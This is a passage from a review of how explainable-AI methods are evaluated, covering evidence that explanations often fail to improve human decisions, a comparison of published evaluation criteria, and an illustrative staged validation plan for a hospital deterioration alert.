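No explanation method significantly improved the results of either the simulated or the real analysts. Martin and colleagues see this agreement as initial evidence for using simulations to choose methods before a user study.

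The simulation's agreement with the real result is weak evidence, because a simulation that could never detect a useful explanation would also have agreed. This one may not have been sensitive enough to detect one, since its estimated loss with the score alone could have been anywhere from 4.7% to 12.7%. On average, the real analysts also lost least without explanations, while the simulated analysts did better with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP.

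Even that apparent benefit may not come from the explanations. Each row of the table uses different payments, and the simulated analysts' results follow the same order as the fraud model's, so some sets of payments may have been easier. On individual payments, the simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did. A more convincing test would use several methods, including at least one that helps analysts, and check whether the simulation identifies it beforehand.

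Language models could make it easier to simulate users because they don't need training for each task. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 image-capable language models as substitutes for participants, and recommend using them alongside user studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, warns that simulations cannot yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls language models unreliable proxies for human users, although it tested conversations with AI agents, not explanations. If simulated users are harder to persuade than real ones, a simulation could miss over-reliance altogether.

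### Why might a better explanation not improve decisions?

**A correct explanation may answer a question the user doesn't have.** Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found, but doesn't help the radiologist decide what to do about it. Similarly, in the fox task, a map can highlight the ears without showing which feature of them the classifier used. Colin and colleagues found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because the ranking of LIME and SHAP reversed in their study when the question changed.

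**The user can't turn the explanation into a better decision.** With LIME, the simulated user could say what raising an input would do almost every time, so the explanations contained nearly all the information needed. People were right only 69% of the time. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the people who guessed despite perfect markings had the same difficulty. This is good evidence about members of the public in short experiments, but professionals might learn to use the explanations with training and feedback.

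**It makes people accept right and wrong outputs alike.** This cause has strong support, including the randomised skin-diagnosis experiment, in which written explanations increased agreement with both correct and incorrect diagnoses. When Nguyen and colleagues altered photographs of dogs to fool a classifier, people who saw heat maps or similar photographs as well as the classifier's confidence tended to accept more of its wrong labels than people who saw only its confidence.

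The benefit of an explanation can depend on how often the AI is wrong. On ordinary dog photographs, people who saw similar photographs as an explanation were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the AI alone and less for people who saw only its confidence. Across the whole test, in which two-thirds of the AI's labels were wrong, the similar photographs lowered people's accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. Automatic measures cannot detect this effect because they don't test whether people accept the AI's wrong labels.

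**Reading an explanation takes time**, though the evidence for this is weaker. Two of the three explanation methods slowed the fraud analysts, but the analysts were checking unusually carefully, which may account for some of the delay. Showing the explanation instead of the full record might help. Martin and colleagues' simulated analysts lost 7.2% of revenue when they saw only the score and TreeInterpreter's explanation, against 7.1% with the full data. With LIME, the same change raised losses from 10.3% to 15.2%. The researchers did not test this design with real analysts, who said that almost any detail could matter when a payment was legitimate.

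**The AI's output already provides most of the benefit.** The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours gained far more from the output than from the heat map. On the everyday photographs that Nguyen and colleagues used, the AI alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw its label and confidence reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. However, one of the heat maps came from software that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier, and people who saw it also beat the AI alone by at least about six points. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing attention to the object.

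Pooled evidence also suggests that explanations add little on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. This comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in other ways, so particular explanations could still help. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, adds that the maps' apparent usefulness depends on the comparison group, for example on whether it saw the AI's output or another kind of explanation.

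### What should change?

#### Validate the model instead

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to verify and certify what a model does instead of trying to explain it to users. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, made a similar case for medicine in 2021. They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades because trials showed that it works, even though no one fully understands how. They argue that trials test what patients care about, and that unreliable explanations only add false reassurance.

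They also cite the JAMA experiment, in which a biased AI with heat maps made clinicians less accurate. But clinicians' accuracy fell at least as much when the same AI had no heat maps, so the experiment doesn't show that the heat maps caused the drop.

The case for testing the model is very strong, but a test can miss faults that don't affect the result. The self-driving car that stopped for every cyclist would have passed a braking test even though its planner could not detect cyclists. Unlike a paracetamol tablet, which stays the same, a model can change in accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner. Certifying a model also would not give a refused borrower the reasons the law requires. Explanations may therefore be useful for some purposes, but they can't replace a trial of the model.

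#### Use interpretable models

Rudin's proposal would largely remove the problem of faithfulness, since an interpretable model is its own explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that interpretable models are preferable when feasible. But a faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. Chen and colleagues also tested a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Its importance scores helped people detect the fault in the data, but did not help them judge whether raising an input would raise the output. They were right 46% of the time with the scores and 49% without. A graph of each input's effect would have shown them this, so researchers also need to test how interpretable models are displayed.

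#### Keep explanations for developers and auditors

Developers and auditors have more time than a doctor at the bedside, and they can follow up a suspicious explanation by changing the input or checking the data. Afroogh and colleagues say that explanation methods have mostly benefited developers, though they were intended mainly for end users. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 76% said explanations had helped at least moderately.

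Those opinions are less reassuring because, in the same survey, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which only four of 11 participants using explanation tools mentioned missing values as a possible fault in the data. Developers may be better placed to use explanations, but researchers still need to measure whether explanations help them find more faults. Restricting explanations to experts would also leave out borrowers and patients who want to contest a decision.

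#### Build explanations for one task

The reversal between LIME and SHAP is a good reason to choose a task before a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating an automatic measure as a hypothesis. Researchers would first test whether it predicts people's performance on a particular task. If it does, they could use it to compare methods for that task without a new user study each time.

This is more promising than looking for one measure that works everywhere, but the savings may be modest. A measure that worked for three analysts at one retailer might fail with new staff, a new model or a different rate of fraud, so it would need rechecking whenever one of these changed substantially.

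#### Settle the foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers keep inventing explanation methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. Of the 617 papers they reviewed, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined a goal for explanations. Deep learning also advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that its researchers could see whether predictions were improving, while explanation researchers have no equally clear sign of progress.

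That reply is convincing about automatic measures, but a well-designed user study provides a sign of progress. Researchers can test whether dermatologists miss fewer melanomas without first agreeing on a definition of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not call for a pause in developing methods, so the disagreement is mainly about priorities.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation of a complex model will be either faithful but too complicated for users, or understandable but unfaithful. This is a serious objection to any short explanation that claims to describe the whole model. It is a weaker objection to a narrow claim, such as that the lender's model would have approved the same application with a 24-month repayment period. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running the model with the new repayment period, and the applicant can understand it without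 knowing how the rest of the model works.

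## What should a validation plan contain?

A hospital that wants its software to explain an alert has to decide which tests the explanation must pass, in what order, and what result would be bad enough to reject the explanation. Published criteria help it choose the tests, but none of the four sets below includes a pass mark.

### Four sets of criteria

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties of a good explanation. Six concern its content, such as whether it is faithful and how much of the model's behaviour it covers. Three concern its presentation, such as its length, and three concern the user, such as whether it suits their needs. No explanation can maximise all twelve, because one that covers more of the model is usually longer. The paper also reviews 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between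 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only selected examples as evidence, and a fifth included tests with users.

Lago and colleagues put their tests in order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and then usefulness. A scorecard reports the results and lists who the explanation is for, what it assumes and when it fails. The researchers tried the first three on their synthetic mammograms but did not test usefulness.

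*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) sets out 14 items for studies of clinical software. Clinicians rate how relevant, coherent and actionable an explanation is on four-point scales. A long hospital stay, for example, is relevant to a patient's risk but gives a nurse nothing to act on. Data scientists report technical properties.

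The five-point checklist from Moshkovitz and colleagues is for research papers. A paper should define what its explanations are for, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that matches its goal, describe a real use, and test the explanations with users in that setting.

| | Twelve properties | FDA staff framework | CLIX-M | Five-point checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
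| Purpose or user | Context | Context of use | Purpose | Definition, application |
| Faithfulness | Correctness | Fidelity | No direct item | Faithfulness |
| Stability | Consistency, continuity | Consistency | Consistency | No item |
| Agreement with experts | Coherence | Plausibility | Coherence, relevance, correctness | No item |
| Effect on users' work | No direct item | Usefulness | Clinicians' ratings of actionability | Test with users |

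Under all four sets, developers should consider the purpose of the explanation or its user, but some of the same terms have different meanings across the sets. Nauta and colleagues use "correctness" for faithfulness, while in CLIX-M it means agreement with a clinical reference such as a radiologist's outline. "Consistency" can refer to how similar explanations are for identical inputs, for slightly altered inputs or after the model is retrained. A plan should therefore specify how each property will be measured.

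A more serious gap in CLIX-M is that a developer could complete all 14 items with explanations that doctors find sensible but that don't reflect what the model did. Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility before faithfulness, which is also risky because an accurate explanation of a faulty model can fail the plausibility test. If a team tests faithfulness first, and an explanation passes but seems implausible, the team has a reason to inspect the model.

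There is no good evidence yet that any of these criteria improve studies or products. Brankovic and colleagues call the CLIX-M checklist provisional and plan a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they reach a consensus. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists CLIX-M, but that doesn't show the checklist works. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction, reports that its explanations satisfied CLIX-M's requirement for plausibility, but the researchers made that assessment themselves. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that no validated instrument covers both technical fidelity and clinical relevance.

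### A plan for a ward alert

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate within eight hours and alerts staff when the risk is high. The hospital has checked that the alerts are accurate enough to use, and now wants to know whether to add an explanation.

The thresholds in this table are illustrative. A real team would have to justify its own before seeing any results.

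| Stage | Measure | Example threshold | Stop if | Passing does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and decision | Past alerts in which a reason could have changed what staff did | 10 of 50 | Fewer than 3 of 50 | That the change would be an improvement |
| Claim | Staff who can correctly restate the message | 18 of 20 | Most still take it for a diagnosis after two rewrites | That the message is true |
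| Ground truth | Cases in which the reference test finds the deciding input of a model with a known rule | 95% | Below 80% | That the test works as well on the real model |
| Faithfulness | Alerts for which the explanation names the most influential measurements | 90% | Below 75% | That the model's reasons make medical sense |
| Stability | Alerts with the same explanation after tiny changes to the readings, and after retraining | 95% and 85% | Below 80% or 60% | That the explanation is accurate |
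| Small study | Gain in correct decisions over the alert alone | 5 points, and better than a placebo | A 5-point gain is very unlikely, or staff accept 10 points more false alarms | That the benefit would last on a busy ward |
| Trial in use | Time from alert to the right treatment | 10 minutes faster, with no extra harm | Deaths or emergency transfers rise by more than chance would explain | That other hospitals would benefit |

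If a result falls between the threshold and the stopping point, the team revises the explanation and repeats the stage with new cases. Reusing the old cases would let the team tune the explanation to the test.

### The decision, the claim and the ground truth

The users are the nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor at once or repeat the observations, and the doctor, who decides what to examine and treat first. An explanation helps only if it could change one of these decisions. Rahman and colleagues concluded from their interviews with intensive care staff that routine decisions, such as allocating beds, often need no explanation. The team therefore goes through 50 past alerts with ward staff and asks whether an explanation would have changed what they did. If it hardly ever would have, the hospital can skip the other stages and show the alert alone.

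The screen shows the message "Alert based mainly on breathing". The exact claim, which an experiment could refute, is that replacing the patient's breathing measurements with those of similar, stable patients would lower the model's risk estimate more than doing the same for circulation, temperature or consciousness. The team treats breathing rate, oxygen level and oxygen supply as one group because they tend to change together.

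One possible ground truth is the vital sign that later sets off the hospital's alarm. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* to test explanations of a similar alert with data from an Australian hospital. For the correct predictions, they checked whether the input with the highest score was the vital sign that set off the alarm. One of their methods, deep Taylor decomposition, traces a neural network's output back through its layers.

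| Model and explanation method | Matched the alarm | Ranked an administrative input first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

An administrative input such as length of stay can't set off an alarm, so it counted as a mismatch even if the model had relied on it. Without those cases, the match was between 75% and 80% for all three. The decision trees may therefore have scored low only because the model relied heavily on length of stay.

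This reference test checks whether an explanation predicts which vital sign will set off the alarm. The on-screen message is a claim about the model, so the ground truth is how the model responds when the team changes its inputs. The team first tries the test on a simple model whose rule the team wrote.

### Faithfulness and stability

The team takes 1,000 past alerts, including false alarms. For each alert, it replaces each group of measurements in turn and records how far the risk estimate falls. If, in 900 of the alerts, the explanation names the group whose replacement caused the largest fall, it is right 90% of the time.

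Suppose the largest fall comes from breathing in 45% of alerts, circulation in 35%, and temperature and consciousness in 10% each. Software that always displayed "breathing" would be right 45% of the time. If the team gave each patient an accurate explanation of a random other patient's alert, it would be right in this share of cases:

0.45² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.345, or 34.5%

The score should fall close to this level when the team swaps explanations between patients. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

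The replacement values could also affect the result, so the team repeats the test using each patient's own earlier, stable readings as replacements. If the software can run the original test quickly enough, it might as well show nurses that test's result instead of a SHAP score. The explanation would then pass the original test automatically, and only the repeat with earlier readings would really check it.

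To test stability, the team alters the readings by less than the measurement error of the bedside equipment, then retrains the model several times on the same data. The ward study by Brankovic and colleagues suggests that shorter explanations are much more stable. Over five training runs, the methods they compared agreed on the most important input for 84% of patients, on the top two for only 20%, and on the top three for fewer than 3%. If the hospital listed three reasons, a different method would give a different list for almost every patient, which is a good argument for naming only one group.

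### A small study with nurses and doctors

Sixty nurses and doctors each judge 24 recorded cases: eight with the alert alone, eight with a placebo explanation and eight with the real explanation. A third of the alerts are false. The placebo is the uninformative sentence "Alert based on recent measurements" rather than a reason taken from another patient, because staff could see from the chart that such a reason was wrong. Senior doctors who know what happened to each patient, but not which message the clinician saw, judge whether the clinician's first action was right.

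This gives 480 decisions for each kind of message. If about 70% are right, the margin of error for the difference between two kinds is about 6 percentage points either way, and larger if the benefit varies a lot between clinicians. The stopping rule would then work as follows:

- **2 points worse than the alert alone:** the true effect is probably no better than a 4-point gain, so the team stops.
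- **1 point better:** a gain of up to 7 points is still possible, so the team recruits more clinicians.
- **6 points better:** the explanation passes if it also beats the placebo, although the true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 12 points.

A survey of opinions would not be enough at this stage. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a similar alert. Feature attributions scored highest on self-reported trust and understanding. They also led clinicians to make the most changes to their rankings of how much each measurement mattered. But the study had no group without explanations and no correct ranking to check against, so the changes could have made the rankings worse.

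Those results are more useful for designing the screen. For instance, 30 of the 39 clinicians preferred to see only the most important factors in a feature attribution. Physicians considered explanations more important after trying them, while nurses' views did not change significantly. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because nurses follow more fixed procedures, so explanations can change less of what they do. The team should therefore report results for nurses and physicians separately.

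### A trial on the wards

In the trial, the hospital randomly assigns whole wards to receive the alert alone or with its explanation, because staff on the same ward would discuss what they had seen. The trial may have to be large. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 362 sepsis alerts in which 30% of nurses and 9% of providers (doctors and other clinicians who direct treatment) reported that an alert had changed how they managed the patient. If doctors changed treatment after 9% of alerts and the explanation improved a third of those changes, the explanation would matter in only 3% of alerts.

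The main measure is the time from the alert to the right treatment, because an effect on deaths would be much harder to detect. An independent committee still monitors deaths and emergency transfers, and can stop the trial early.

Few projects seem to get this far. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported explanations, but few showed how these would change what clinicians did or improve outcomes.

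### The same plan for other users

| | Refused loan applicant | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Correct an error, challenge the refusal or reapply | Take over, slow down or carry on |
| Claim | "A card balance below £2,000 would have led to approval" | "The planner chose to brake because it detected a stopped vehicle" |
| Ground truth | The model's decision after the lender changes the balance and every input calculated from it | The planner's choice in a simulation without the detected vehicle |
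| Small study | Applicants look for planted errors in invented decisions | Drivers predict the car's next move, including when the explanation is wrong |
| Trial in use | Errors corrected and credit obtained within a year | Timing of takeovers on a closed track |
| Stop if | Applicants who make the change are still refused | Reading the display delays takeovers |

A hospital can respond to a failed test by removing the explanation. US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, so they would have to change the explanation method or the model instead.

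### After release

The hospital keeps the 1,000 test alerts and repeats the faithfulness and stability tests whenever the developer updates the model. If the explanation changes for more than, say, 10% of those alerts, the hospital also repeats the small study. Old test cases can't reveal a change in the patients, so the hospital needs to test recent alerts too, especially when it opens a new type of ward or buys new monitors.

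Each month, it checks how many alerts were real, how often the explanation named each group of measurements, and how often staff acted on real and false alerts. These figures matter even if the model stays the same, because a change in the patients could make real alerts rarer. An explanation that makes staff act on more alerts, both real and false, could then become harmful, as in the earlier loan example.

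The alert can also change the data the model receives. In the ward study by Brankovic and colleagues, the number of recorded vital signs was one of the most important inputs. Nurses would probably take more readings after an alert, so a high number could result from the model's own alerts.

Staff may also stop reading the explanations. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting to know a system, and less once they trust its predictions. After a year, the hospital could again compare the alert with its explanation to the alert alone, and remove the explanation if it no longer helps.
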